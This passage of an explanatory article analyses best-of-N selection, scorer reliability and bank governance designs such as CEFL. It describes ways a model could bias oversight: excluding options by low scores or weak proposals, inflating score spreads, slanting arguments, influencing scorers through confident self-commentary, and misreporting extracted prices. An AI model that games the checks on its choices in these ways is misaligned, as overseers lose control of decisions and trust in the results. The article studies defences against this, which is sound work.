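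Sampling candidates independently makes them somewhat less varied. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) compared independent sampling with two alternatives on equal budgets: asking for all the candidates in one reply, and asking for them one after another with the earlier ones in context. Both alternatives gave more diverse candidates of comparable quality. This makes sense because a model that has its earlier answers in context can avoid repeating them. Someone who only wants a better median function may as well ask for all the versions together, but someone who wants to limit the model's control over a purchase has a reason to sample independently and accept more repetition.

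### Widening the pool

Adding a second generator helps on problems the first never solves. Chen and colleagues give the example of two models and two problems, where each model solves a different problem in 20% of its attempts and never solves the other. Eight samples from one model have an 83% chance of including a correct answer to the problem it can solve, and no chance for the other. Taking four samples from each model instead gives a 59% chance on both problems.

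In one set of experiments, accuracy on graduate-level multiple-choice questions rose from 45% to 55% as N grew to 64, using a mixed pool of answers from two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The mixture beat either model alone at larger N. The same two models also judged the answers in pairs, so better judging may explain part of the gain. On philosophy questions, Llama alone gained more than the mixture. A second model also cannot supply what both leave out, and two models that learned from much the same text may both have hardly any trace of Halden.

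A program or a person can supply the options instead. The company could take every supplier from a trade register and have the model write one proposal for each, which guarantees that Halden is included. The model can still write Halden's proposal badly, so the program should also read prices and delivery dates from the register. If the model only scores a pool built by others, it cannot keep any option out, which *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* states as a formal proposition. But whoever compiles the register can then leave suppliers out. The method also requires options that can be listed, unlike all the possible essays on a subject.

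When a list is impossible, the operator can add a *standing default*, an option that is always in the pool and wins unless a candidate beats it by a set margin or reaches a set score. The closest theory comes from an economics model in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018), in which a "principal" hands a search to an "agent" with different interests. The agent examines n options and shows the principal only one, which the principal may accept or reject. The paper proves that if the principal announces a suitable minimum value beforehand, it gets on average at least half of what it would have got by searching through n options itself, however far the two parties' interests diverge.

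For example, suppose there are eight options (n = 8), and each is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1 to the principal. A principal who searched them directly would get 0.89 on average. An agent with exactly opposite tastes would show the worst of the eight, worth 0.11 on average. If the principal accepts nothing below 0.76, the agent has to offer an option that reaches that value whenever there is one, which happens 89% of the time. The principal then gets at least 0.68 on average, even counting a rejection as zero.

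The result fits language models fairly well, since a model that reasons before answering may consider many options and show only one per call. But it rests on conditions that a selection system may not meet. The principal must know n and how the values are distributed, and must judge the offered option's value correctly, whereas a scorer gives only a proxy for that value. The agent must also prefer an accepted offer to a rejection. If the default is "keep the present supplier" and the model favours that supplier, it can secure the default by writing eight proposals poor enough to be rejected. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) shows that when agents see the options one at a time and must decide on each before seeing the next, the principal's guaranteed share falls, in the worst case, from a fixed fraction to the order of 1/n.

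Operators can also require variety directly, for example by discarding near-duplicates or by requiring proposals from at least four countries. In the banking tests of de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, switching off a rule that spread the selection over two categories raised the average success rate of scripted attacks from 0.453 to 0.573. That rule acted on candidates the model had not written, whereas a model that writes its own can meet the country quota with one strong domestic proposal and three weak foreign ones, so the pool passes the variety check without offering a real choice. Discarding duplicates and sampling again brings in rarer options, but N in the formulas above must then count every call, including those whose output the program discarded.

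The last remedy gives the scorer more chances to choose but leaves the pool narrow. The program samples eight opening paragraphs, keeps the best, samples eight continuations of it, and repeats until the text is complete. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence bound then grows with the number of rounds, so ten rounds with N = 8 allow up to 12 nats instead of 1.2. But each continuation starts from the winning text, which gives the model information about the scorer while it is still writing. The scorer must also be able to grade unfinished work, which rules out the ten median tests because they cannot run on half a function.

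## What goes into the scorer

Even with a varied pool of candidates, the result depends on how well the scorer ranks them. Scorers range from compilers to model judges. Those that cover more of what people want from an output usually rely more on a model's judgment.

### Compilers, tests, proofs and simulations

All four median functions would get past a compiler, even version C, because a compiler checks only that code is well formed.

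Tests go further because they run the code, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for real issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for their inconsistency (they accepted just 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected patches were only badly written, while others broke other code or did not fix the issue. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the share may be different today, but improving the generator does not add style checks to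 a fixed set of tests.

Tests also reject good code. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. According to OpenAI, the first problem arose because developers had written the tests to validate one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

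Adding tests can catch more wrong programs, but the added tests can also reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers used to train language models. In one study, researchers gave the problems in the Codex paper about 80 times as many tests, and measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. In another, researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were actually wrong.

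If nobody has written tests, a model can write them, but the scorer is then less independent than it looks, because running the tests is mechanical but a model decided what they check. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a model to write tests for software patches. For most problems, fewer than 20% of its tests could tell the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests failed on every patch because they contained bugs. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

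Proof checkers give the most reliable verdicts of any scorer, but only on whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small core program called the kernel does this checking. Someone must first translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation matches the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 translated problems from five benchmarks and their variants, and found machine-checked evidence of 398 defects, including false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model can prove such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics. Other translations look right but mean something different, for example because subtraction of natural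 numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

A simulator has a similar weakness, because it can only check what its designers represented. Ramesh and Huang tested robot plans with a program that tracks facts such as whether an object is in a container. The program could not represent whether a stove was on, so in two of their ten standard scenes a plan could succeed without turning it on. They also gave credit for smooth arm movements, which seems a sensible proxy for safety. In an early run with simulated physics, smoother plans were less safe because they gave the arm's controller less time to settle.

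### Rules over structured fields

Some rules read a field in the candidate instead of running anything. In the supplier example, a program can check that the price is below a limit and that the delivery date is before the deadline. Such rules are exact and take little compute, and anyone can inspect them. But the value in the field may be untrue, and the rules work only if the program can parse the format the model used.

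A scorer can fail to recognise that two answers have the same value when they are written differently, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based programs that check mathematics answers against an answer key. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. These wrongful rejections became more common with stronger generators, because those models solved harder problems with more complicated answers. A selection run rarely has an answer key, but it has the same problem of matching formats.

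A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The form of the answer matters too. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that another model considered correct, and it did worst on lists and free text. The other model was sometimes wrong, so the share of correct answers that the checker rejected may be lower than 77.8%.

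These errors matter less with best-of-N than with a single attempt. If a checker wrongly rejects 14% of acceptable candidates at random, it rejects all of them in a pool of three acceptable candidates 0.3% of the time. In practice the errors cluster, because a generator that writes "two weeks" in one proposal will probably write it in the next. The simplest remedy is to require a fixed format, such as a price in euros and a date in numerals, and to count any other format as a failure. Another is to send only the rejected candidates to a model for a second opinion. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this recovered about 3 percentage points of the correct answers, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. However, a candidate can then be accepted solely on a model's judgment.

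### Learned reward models and model judges

A *learned reward model* scores each candidate after training on examples that people or programs have labelled. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early example, a verifier for school mathematics. These models can score qualities that nobody knows how to define with rules, and their fine-grained scores can rank candidates that pass the same number of tests. But they give high scores to whatever distinguished the good examples from the bad ones in training, which may not be what makes a candidate good.

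*R2E-Gym* drew 26 attempts at each software problem and trained a model to pick the best. The model picked a correct patch for 42.8% of problems, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt and 64.4% for a perfect chooser. It read both the patch and the generator's running commentary on its own work. A version trained to read only the patch was right for 37.6% of problems, so including the commentary improved the results. But the commentary also lets the generator influence the choice by sounding confident. On one incorrect patch, the scorer's attention was highest on passages where the generator claimed success, including a claim that it had dealt with unusual cases.

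Training the scorer to predict something more specific than "correct" or "incorrect" may help. The scorer in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a full test report for each patch without running any tests. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier learned scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. However, a patch that the scorer predicts will pass may still fail the real tests.

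*SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a learned scorer's accuracy and *calibration* are as important as its success at picking winners. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 80% of the patches it scores at 0.8 are correct. Poor calibration doesn't matter if the program only picks the highest score, but it matters a great deal if the program should return no winner when every score is too low, or if it combines the score with others.

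A model judge needs instructions but no special training. Ramesh and Huang asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 10 and described what 0, 5 and 10 should mean. Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One learned reward model in their review erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

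### Hard checks first, then a sum of logarithms

Most practical scorers combine several of these measurements. Some properties are not negotiable, such as whether code compiles, and these become *hard checks*, which remove a candidate whatever its other merits. The rest become *soft factors*, graded scores that count towards a total. Ramesh and Huang convert each soft factor to a number between 0 and 1 and add up the logarithms:

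$$S(a)=\sum_v w_v \ln p_v(a)$$

Here p_v(a) is candidate a's score on factor v, and w_v is the weight of that factor. Only candidates that pass every hard check get a total. The logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of anything smaller is negative, so a candidate that scores 1 on every factor has a total of 0, and any lower score reduces the total.

Suppose three versions of a program have scores for readability and security, with equal weights of 1.

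| Version | Compiles | Readability | Security | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.80 |
| F | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.71 |
| G | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – |

E and F tie on a plain sum of their scores. With logarithms, F ranks higher because its scores are more balanced, and a low score on one factor lowers the total more than a high score on the other raises it. G scores highest on both factors but is excluded because it doesn't compile.

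The weights can reverse this result. If readability counts at least 1.34 times as much as security, E wins. The way a factor is converted to the 0–1 scale can also act as a hidden weight. If a badly calibrated reward model outputs the square of the correct score, it still ranks the candidates in the same order, but its weight in the total doubles, because ln p² = 2 ln p.

Ramesh and Huang set their conversions by hand. For a robot carrying something past a fragile object, they convert the smallest distance m, in metres, with the formula

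$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-30(m-0.10)}}$$

A gap of 20 cm gives 0.95, a gap of 10 cm gives 0.5, and a gap of 5 cm gives 0.18. Their natural logarithms are −0.05, −0.69 and −1.70, so the penalty grows quickly as the gap shrinks. The choice of 10 cm as the midpoint affects the result as much as any weight does, and it needs a justification.

Factors that matter for safety, such as this distance, have a separate term in their full equation, and it appears to have the wrong sign. As printed, the equation subtracts λ ln c, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Since ln c is negative, subtracting it adds to the total, and with λ = 1 the plan that passes within 5 cm would gain 1.70 points while the plan that keeps 20 cm away would gain only 0.05. The accompanying text says that near-violations should lower the score, and the appendix confirms that a higher c means a safer plan. Anyone who uses the equation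 should therefore add the term:

$$S(a)=\sum_v w_v \ln p_v(a)+\sum_k \lambda_k \ln c_k(a)$$

The misprint probably didn't affect the experiments. In one robot scene, the safety term made the program choose a plan that used a less fragile object, which is the effect it should have.

Hard checks need care too, because they can remove good candidates. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of acceptable candidates and their errors are independent, together they remove about 14%. In one of Ramesh and Huang's tasks, the check for whether a program runs rejected a correct one, because the test environment blocked a file operation that the task required.

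Other designs use the two kinds of score in a different order. *R2E-Gym* first uses its learned scorer to shortlist patches, then picks the one that passes the most tests, using the learned score to break ties. The learned scorer and the tests each reached about 43% alone, and together they reached 51%. The shortlist contributed 1.2 percentage points of that, probably because it removed poor patches that faulty tests would have passed. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which covers training models for mathematics, also ties a reward model's graded scores to the result of a rule-based check.

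### The Ramesh and Huang experiments

Ramesh and Huang built this kind of scorer for four types of task and then removed its parts one by one. Their framework uses models in three roles. A *drafting* model generates the candidates. A *configuring* model sets the weights for each task and must keep them between 0.5 and 2. *Scoring* models judge qualities that no program can measure. People choose the hard checks in advance for each type of task.

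The first benchmark, CWEval, has 25 Python tasks that require correct and secure code. The hard checks are that the code parses, loads and runs once without an error. LiveCodeBench has 150 competitive programming problems and uses the same hard checks. LIBERO has 15 scenes for a robot arm, five of them with added obstacles. A plan must be readable, refer to objects that exist and use positions the arm can reach. HotpotQA has 50 questions to answer from supplied documents. An answer must not be empty or a refusal, must cite documents that exist and must suit the type of question. Each pool held 12 candidates on LIBERO and 8 on the other benchmarks.

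The table compares four ways of choosing from the same pools: taking the first sample, taking the one the generator gave the highest average probability, using the full framework, and using it with all weights equal. LiveCodeBench scores are the share of tests passed. The other scores combine correctness or success with safety.

| Benchmark | Generator | First sample | Most confident | Framework | Equal weights |
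|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| CWEval | Qwen3-Coder | 0.630 | 0.680 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| CWEval | Codestral | 0.662 | 0.626 | 0.757 | 0.775 |
| CWEval | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.529 | 0.465 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.481 | 0.463 | 0.656 | 0.643 |
| LiveCodeBench | Codestral | 0.380 | 0.376 | 0.587 | 0.568 |
| LIBERO | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.80 | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
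| LIBERO | InternVL3 | 0.87 | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| LIBERO | Gemma 4 | 0.87 | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| LIBERO | Pixtral | 0.80 | – | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | gpt-oss-20B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA | Phi-4 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma 4 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The framework beat the first sample in ten of the fourteen rows, tied in two and lost in two. It helped most where the first sample was weak and hardly at all where it was good. On LIBERO, Gemma 4 wrote identical plans in 13 of the 15 scenes, so there was almost nothing to choose between. All the generators were open models small enough to run on one desktop-class computer. Stronger generators with better first samples would probably gain less on the same tasks.

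On CWEval's coding tasks, selecting by the generator's own confidence did worse than picking at random among the candidates that passed the hard checks, for all four generators. Confidence was highest for fluent, ordinary-looking code that failed the tests. On HotpotQA, confidence was the best method for Phi-4 and Gemma 4, but it failed with gpt-oss-20B, whose highest-confidence answers were often short and wrong.

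Choosing weights for each task added nothing measurable. Equal weights did better than the framework's weights in five rows, worse in three and the same in six. On LiveCodeBench, using the test pass rate as the only soft factor did better still, scoring 0.676 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.601 for Codestral. Adding code complexity and a judge's opinion of code quality made selection worse. On LIBERO, one factor alone (the share of steps whose preconditions hold when the robot reaches them) matched the framework for three generators and beat it for Pixtral, 0.87 to 0.73.

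Ramesh and Huang say this is because candidates that pass the hard checks have very similar soft scores. Similar scores do not fully explain it, since different weights can still reverse a narrow lead. But the weights cannot affect the choice when candidates tie on every factor or when one candidate is at least as good as the rest on all of them.

They also let the generator set the weights, which their own design forbids. This did no measurable harm, and the generator's weights did slightly better than the separate configuring model's for three of the four CWEval generators and for both on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-Coder, however, the program had to fall back on equal weights in 20 of 25 tasks. The result is weak evidence that generators can safely set weights in general, because the generator set them in a separate prompt, within fixed limits, and had no reason to prefer one candidate over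 another. The lack of harm may also just reflect that the weights hardly affect the choice.

Several features of the experiments probably inflate the gains. On CWEval, the scorer appears to choose outputs using the same tests that later measure success. Two HotpotQA factors use information from the correct answers, which no real user would have. When no candidate passes the hard checks, the framework returns no winner (*abstention*), which counts as perfectly safe. Qwen3-Coder's safety score on CWEval rose from 0.66 to 0.94, but the framework abstained on 16% of those tasks, which could account for more than half of the rise. Abstention does not inflate the combined score in the table, because an abstention counts as zero for correctness.

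Using the final tests may also have made the weights look less important than they are, since the other factors have little effect on the choice when one is very good. Weights might matter more for a company with poor tests and several mediocre factors.

The samples are also small. One scene changes the score by 0.07 on LIBERO, and one task changes it by 0.04 on CWEval, so Qwen3-Coder's rise from 0.630 to 0.750 on CWEval amounts to three tasks. The LiveCodeBench gains, on 150 problems, are much harder to attribute to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence for comparing several candidates and using good hard checks than for any particular way of weighting the rest.

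When Ramesh and Huang sent the list of failed checks back to Qwen3-Coder for one revision, its CWEval score rose further, from 0.750 to 0.850. Half of the six revisions they kept only added a missing import, a line that loads a code library. This feedback also gives the generator information about the scorer, as it does in Kambhampati and colleagues' planning system.

### Where the scorer gets its inputs

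A fixed formula does not make a scorer independent if a language model supplies its inputs, as with the yes/no questions in the deterministic-picker tutorial. Suppose the supplier program picks the lowest price, and a language model reads each supplier's website and fills in the price. If the model enters €9,000 for a firm that charges €11,000, the program may wrongly pick that firm, and rerunning it on the same prices will repeat the error. If the generator fills in the prices, it can determine the result without changing the formula.

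The blog post *If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?* (hexisteme, 2026) describes such a failure in a program that scores software libraries and other candidates for adoption. One candidate scored 94 out of 100 and got the verdict "adopt", although nine of its values came from a model's reading of web pages and only one from a verified source. The program required a minimum number of verified values but never checked whether the score was based on them. After a repair, the candidate got the verdict "avoid". This is one person's account of one system, but the fault could occur in any scorer that counts sources without tracking which values it uses.

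The repair has three parts. First, a value counts as verified only if the program fetched it from an address on an approved list, whatever label the model attached. Second, only verified values can raise a candidate's score, and the program replaces all others with a cautious default. Third, unfavorable information lowers the score even if it is unverified, so a model cannot hide a warning by giving it a weak source.

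A rule that lets unverified claims lower a candidate's score but not raise it protects a yes/no decision about one candidate better than it protects a choice among several. Suppose Halden is the cheapest supplier, but the model is biased towards a rival. If the model adds an unverified claim that Halden often delivers late, Halden's score falls and the rival wins, even though the rival's own score has not risen. For a ranking, it would be safer to check an unverified warning before scoring than to penalise the candidate automatically.

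Verifying the address also has limits, as hexisteme acknowledges. A model that controls its own browsing can open the right page and still misreport the price or leave out a surcharge. The remedy is to have a separate program fetch the same page again, compare the values and keep the original response for later inspection. Reading prices straight from a trade register avoids the problem.

Some inputs to the scorer have to come from a model. The HotpotQA checks can confirm that a cited document exists, but a model has to judge whether the document supports the answer. Even a proof checker can depend on a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a system in which software translates each answer into a formal statement before a program tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct, because it accepts a valid proof even when the statement was translated wrongly.

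## The Candidate Expansion and Freezing Layer and its tests in banking

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's banking design reverses the roles of best-of-N to rule out selection-by-negation. One fixed program fills and closes the pool, the model only scores its options, and another fixed program makes the choice.

The drawback is that the model again influences which candidate is chosen. The selection program relies mainly on the model's scores, so it needs defences against a model that scores strategically.

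### A closed catalogue and a scoring model

The Candidate Expansion and Freezing Layer (CEFL) is the program that fills the pool. It has no goal, does not learn and keeps no memory of earlier runs. It takes a task description, some context and a random seed, and produces a pool that is deliberately larger than necessary so that a plausible option is less likely to be missing. The seed makes the pool hard to predict but easy to reproduce afterwards.

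In the first paper's experiments, the options were AI agents. A bank needs to pick an agent for a task, such as finding fraud in a set of payments. CEFL compares the task with a small, fixed catalogue of agents, which lists each agent's risk, stability, speed and ease of auditing. It then puts the closest matches and some extra agents into the pool.

The model scores each agent for utility, risk and stability, and writes arguments for and against it. It may reason in any way it likes, but it cannot change the settings of the next component, the *reducer*. This is the design's selection rule, and it has six stages:

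1. It removes every candidate that breaks a fixed rule, such as a legal requirement.
2. It measures how widely the model's scores are spread. If the spread exceeds a limit (0.18 in the tests), it rescales the scores or gives all candidates equal weight, so that the model cannot decide the outcome with one extreme score.
3. It removes every candidate that another one equals or beats on all measures and beats on at least one. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto frontier*. This avoids having to decide how much utility is worth how much safety.
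4. It sorts the candidates into categories and limits how many may come from each.
5. It removes every candidate that falls below a minimum score (0.3 in the tests) on any measure.
6. It holds a weighted lottery among the rest, with a seed that commit–reveal keeps hidden until the model has finished scoring.

Here is an invented example with six agents. Higher scores are better, and stage 4 allows two agents per category.

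| Agent | Category | Utility | Safety | Stability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Enters the lottery |
| 2 | Payments | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Enters the lottery |
| 3 | Payments | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Out at stage 3, because agent 2 beats it on everything |
| 4 | Networks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Enters the lottery |
| 5 | Networks | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.80 | Out at stage 5, because its safety score is too low |
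| 6 | Networks | – | – | – | Out at stage 1, because it lacks a legal approval |

The order of the stages matters. Agent 5 takes one of its category's two places at stage 4 and then drops out at stage 5. If stage 4 had allowed only one agent per category and agent 5 had taken that place, no networks agent would have reached the lottery.

The example also shows that a scoring model can still exclude an option. If it gives agent 4 a safety score of 0.29, stage 5 removes that agent. Agent 4 remains in the closed pool, as the design guarantees, but the people who make the final decision never see it.

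The last component, the *presentation gate*, controls what those people receive. It blocks any option that lacks an argument for it, an argument against it, or a required disclosure, and it puts the remaining options in random order. If faults recur, a circuit breaker restricts or stops the output until a person has looked at the problem.

### Scripted attacks on fifteen tasks

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on five tasks in each of three areas: fraud detection, payment system monitoring and quarterly business reviews. They used five scripted attacks, each of which altered the scores or the arguments in a fixed way, and did not name a language model. Their threat model assumes an agent that knows the rules and learns from earlier runs. The scripts do neither, so the tests may well understate what a capable model could do.

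An attack counted as successful if it biased the options that reached the decision-maker without triggering a block. Against the full system, the average success rate was 0.453, which is consistent with 34 successes in 75 runs, with one run for each pairing of a task and an attack.

Success rates varied greatly by type of attack. Averaged over the full system and its variants, the rate was 0.833 for inflating the spread of the scores, 0.748 for bunching the scores near the minimum, and 0.300 for slanting the arguments. Attempts to influence the order of presentation never worked, as one would expect when a program shuffles the options.

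This attack succeeded in 0.833 of its runs, and the system released nothing in the other 0.167, so the attack succeeded every time the system released anything. Stage 2 of the reducer is meant to stop this attack. Switching that stage off raised the average success rate of all five attacks from 0.453 to 0.493, which is three more successes in 75 runs. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that limiting the spread is necessary, but three extra successes are too few to show that.

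The paper also reports that exposing the random seed made the attack aimed at it more successful, but the average over all attacks did not change, so a fall for other attacks must have offset any such rise. Two variants reduced the attack success rate to zero, one by raising the minimum risk score to 0.95 and the other by requiring an additional disclosure, but both blocked every run and so produced no useful output.

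The paper's main claim is more modest than full protection. It is that a model may influence the result but cannot guarantee it. The evidence comes from an index of how far the system favours one option:

$$\max_y\left(P(y)-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Here P(y) is the probability that option y reaches the decision-maker, and n is the number of options that do. In the full system, the index averaged 0.814, so the favourite typically got through more than 81% of the time. This figure is hard to reconcile with the definition. The test settings suggest that the reducer passes on two or three options, but the index cannot exceed 0.67 with three and needs at least six to reach 0.814. Perhaps the researchers divided by the size of the whole pool instead of n. In either case, an index this high means that influencing the result is close to guaranteeing it.

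De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also claim an improvement over conventional systems that rank options by a single total score, but they did not test such a system. They caution that the catalogue was small, most settings had few runs, and they did not fully work out the margins of error.

CEFL prevents the model from removing candidates from the pool, so the tests included no attack based on selection-by-negation. But a rival can still be excluded by giving it low scores, and none of the five scripts tried this.

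### Proposition 1 and its two conditions

In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, published in May 2026, de la Chica Rodriguez and Carlos Martí-González state the claim about omission formally. Let C be the pool, and let φ stand for the scoring model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Proposition 1 has two conditions:

- C is complete before the model starts scoring.
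- A random process that does not depend on φ generates C.

If both hold, the model cannot keep any member of C out of the set that later review evaluates. Under the first condition, the pool is already fixed when the model begins, so the model cannot remove any candidates. Under the second, no change to the model's parameters can affect which candidates enter the pool. The model's scores can therefore influence only how the candidates are ranked.

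The proposition covers only the members of C and assumes that later review considers all of them. In the February design, a reducer uses the model's scores to remove candidates before people see the rest, so the proposition does not protect agent 4 in the example above.

The second condition fails when the scoring model also writes the candidates, as in best-of-N. Its parameters then determine p, the probability that one call produces a given candidate, and therefore the candidate's chance of entering a pool of N, which is 1−(1−p)^N. If further training lowers p from 10% to zero, the chance of entering a pool of three falls from 27% to zero. Closing the pool before scoring does not prevent this. Neither does hiding the random seed, because the seed only selects among outputs whose probabilities the parameters have already set.

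Using a different model to write the candidates could meet the second condition as stated, because φ refers only to the scoring model. But the model that writes the candidates could leave options out, and Proposition 1 does not apply to it.

### Who writes the three candidates?

The follow-up uses CEFL for another kind of choice: whether to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each bank case. CEFL supplies three candidate decisions through random sampling, and a deterministic rule picks the best one. The researchers say this takes three model calls per case. They name only one model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, and don't specify whether it writes the candidates or what makes one candidate the best.

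Perhaps a program draws three of the five decisions at random and calls the model once to assess each. Proposition 1 could then apply. But if all five decisions were equally likely to be drawn, the right one would be missing from 40% of the pools, which is hard to reconcile with the system's reported accuracy of 90.9%.

The other possibility is that Llama writes three answers and a fixed rule picks one. That fits the accuracy better, but it would make the system an ordinary best-of-3, to which Proposition 1 does not apply. One experiment "returns candidate generation to the agent", which suggests that the first arrangement was intended. The paper does not make clear which arrangement was used, so its results cannot count as a test of a pool the model had no part in writing.

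### Rules that decide a third of the cases

De la Chica Rodriguez and Martí-González generated 300 artificial cases for each of four conditions. Each case has a risk score, a score for how complete the file is, an amount of money and up to five warning flags for issues such as sanctions or money laundering. In one set-up, Llama received the bank's policy as text and applied it alone. The other set-up added four mechanisms: fixed rules called hard gates, a check on the wording of the model's arguments, CEFL and a sealed random seed.

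Under normal conditions, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 90.9%, and the Matthews correlation between the system's decisions and the correct ones rose from 0.433 to 0.884. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The hard gates work without the model. One declines any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and another defers any case whose file is less than 15% complete. Together the gates decided 32.7% of the cases, sometimes by overriding the model's answer.

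The gates had an advantage that they would not have in a real bank. A formula determined the correct decisions from the same risk scores, flags and completeness scores that the gates use. For example, the correct decision for a risk score above 0.85 was "decline". A real bank has no formula that defines the right answer, so its gates would make mistakes that this test cannot reveal.

Even with this advantage, the gates may not account for the whole gain in accuracy. If they had decided 32.7% of the cases correctly, and the model alone had got all of those wrong, accuracy would have risen from 42.2% to 74.9%, and something else would have to explain the remaining 16 points to 90.9%. However, neither 42.2% nor 90.9% is a whole number of cases out of 300, so the researchers may have calculated accuracy on a subset. About 40% of the cases had a clear-cut answer, and the gates may well have decided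 a much larger share of those.

The second result, on explanations, shows the effect of the gates more clearly. When a system defers a case, a human reviewer has to find out what is missing and why it matters. The researchers used a checklist to score whether each deferral gave specific details, explained the problem and stated what would resolve it. With the text policy alone, 27.3% of deferrals were too vague to be useful, compared with 7.4% with the four mechanisms.

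But the checklist applied only to the deferrals that the model wrote. Deferrals by a gate use a template and automatically received full marks, on the grounds that the template cites the exact score and threshold. Those two numbers are useful to a reviewer, but they don't meet every item on the checklist. The paper's sample template mentions no warning flag, customer, country or amount, so on the checklist it could score at most 0.7 out of 1 for specificity.

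Every deferral by a gate therefore improves the average, but the model's own writing did not improve. Under the four mechanisms, about 41% of the deferrals it wrote itself were too vague, compared with 27.3% under the text policy. The researchers call these figures comparable and acknowledge that the gain comes from the gates.

These percentages are based on small counts. Given the reported uncertainty, 27.3% could well be three vague deferrals out of eleven. The fall to 7.4% under normal conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons).

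The researchers draw what they call their central finding from a condition in which they removed information from the case files. Accuracy under the four mechanisms fell to 38.8%, only slightly above the text policy's 33.1%, but the average score for the information in the deferrals rose from 0.766 to 0.852, the highest in the study. They conclude that the quality of governance can hold up when accuracy falls, and that banks should measure the two separately.

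The advice is sensible, but much of the effect comes from the scoring method. Removing information lowered the average completeness of the files from 0.52 to about 0.26. Below 0.3, a gate takes over and defers the case, or escalates it if the risk is high. More of the deferrals therefore came from templates that automatically receive full marks. Each case also kept the correct decision assigned to its complete file, so deferring the incomplete file could count as an error even where a careful official would have deferred it too. The experiment does show that a fixed rule keeps deferring incomplete cases however the model behaves.

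### Taking the parts away one at a time

The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time and predicted which measure would get worse.

| Change | Measure expected to get worse | Full system | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check on the wording of arguments | Share of vague deferrals | 0.074 | 0.109 |
| Model generates the candidates | Susceptibility to framing | 0.260 | 0.237 |
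| Model has access to the random seed | Sensitivity to the seed | 0.070 | 0.071 |
| No option to defer | Share of damaged files newly flagged | 0.550 | 0.500 |

To measure susceptibility to framing, they reordered the information in each case and softened the language about risk, kept all the numbers the same, and counted how often the decision changed. They expected more changes when the model generated its own candidates, but the decision changed in 71 of 300 cases, compared with 78 under CEFL. This result does not support the prediction, though a difference of seven cases does not show that the model is better than CEFL at generating candidates.

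The framing tests also don't measure selection-by-negation, which CEFL is meant to prevent. A model that never proposes "decline" would omit it under both wordings, so its decisions might not change and it would seem resistant to framing. Neither paper reports an experiment on selection-by-negation, which would have to train or instruct a model to avoid one decision and then count how often that decision reached the pool with and without CEFL.

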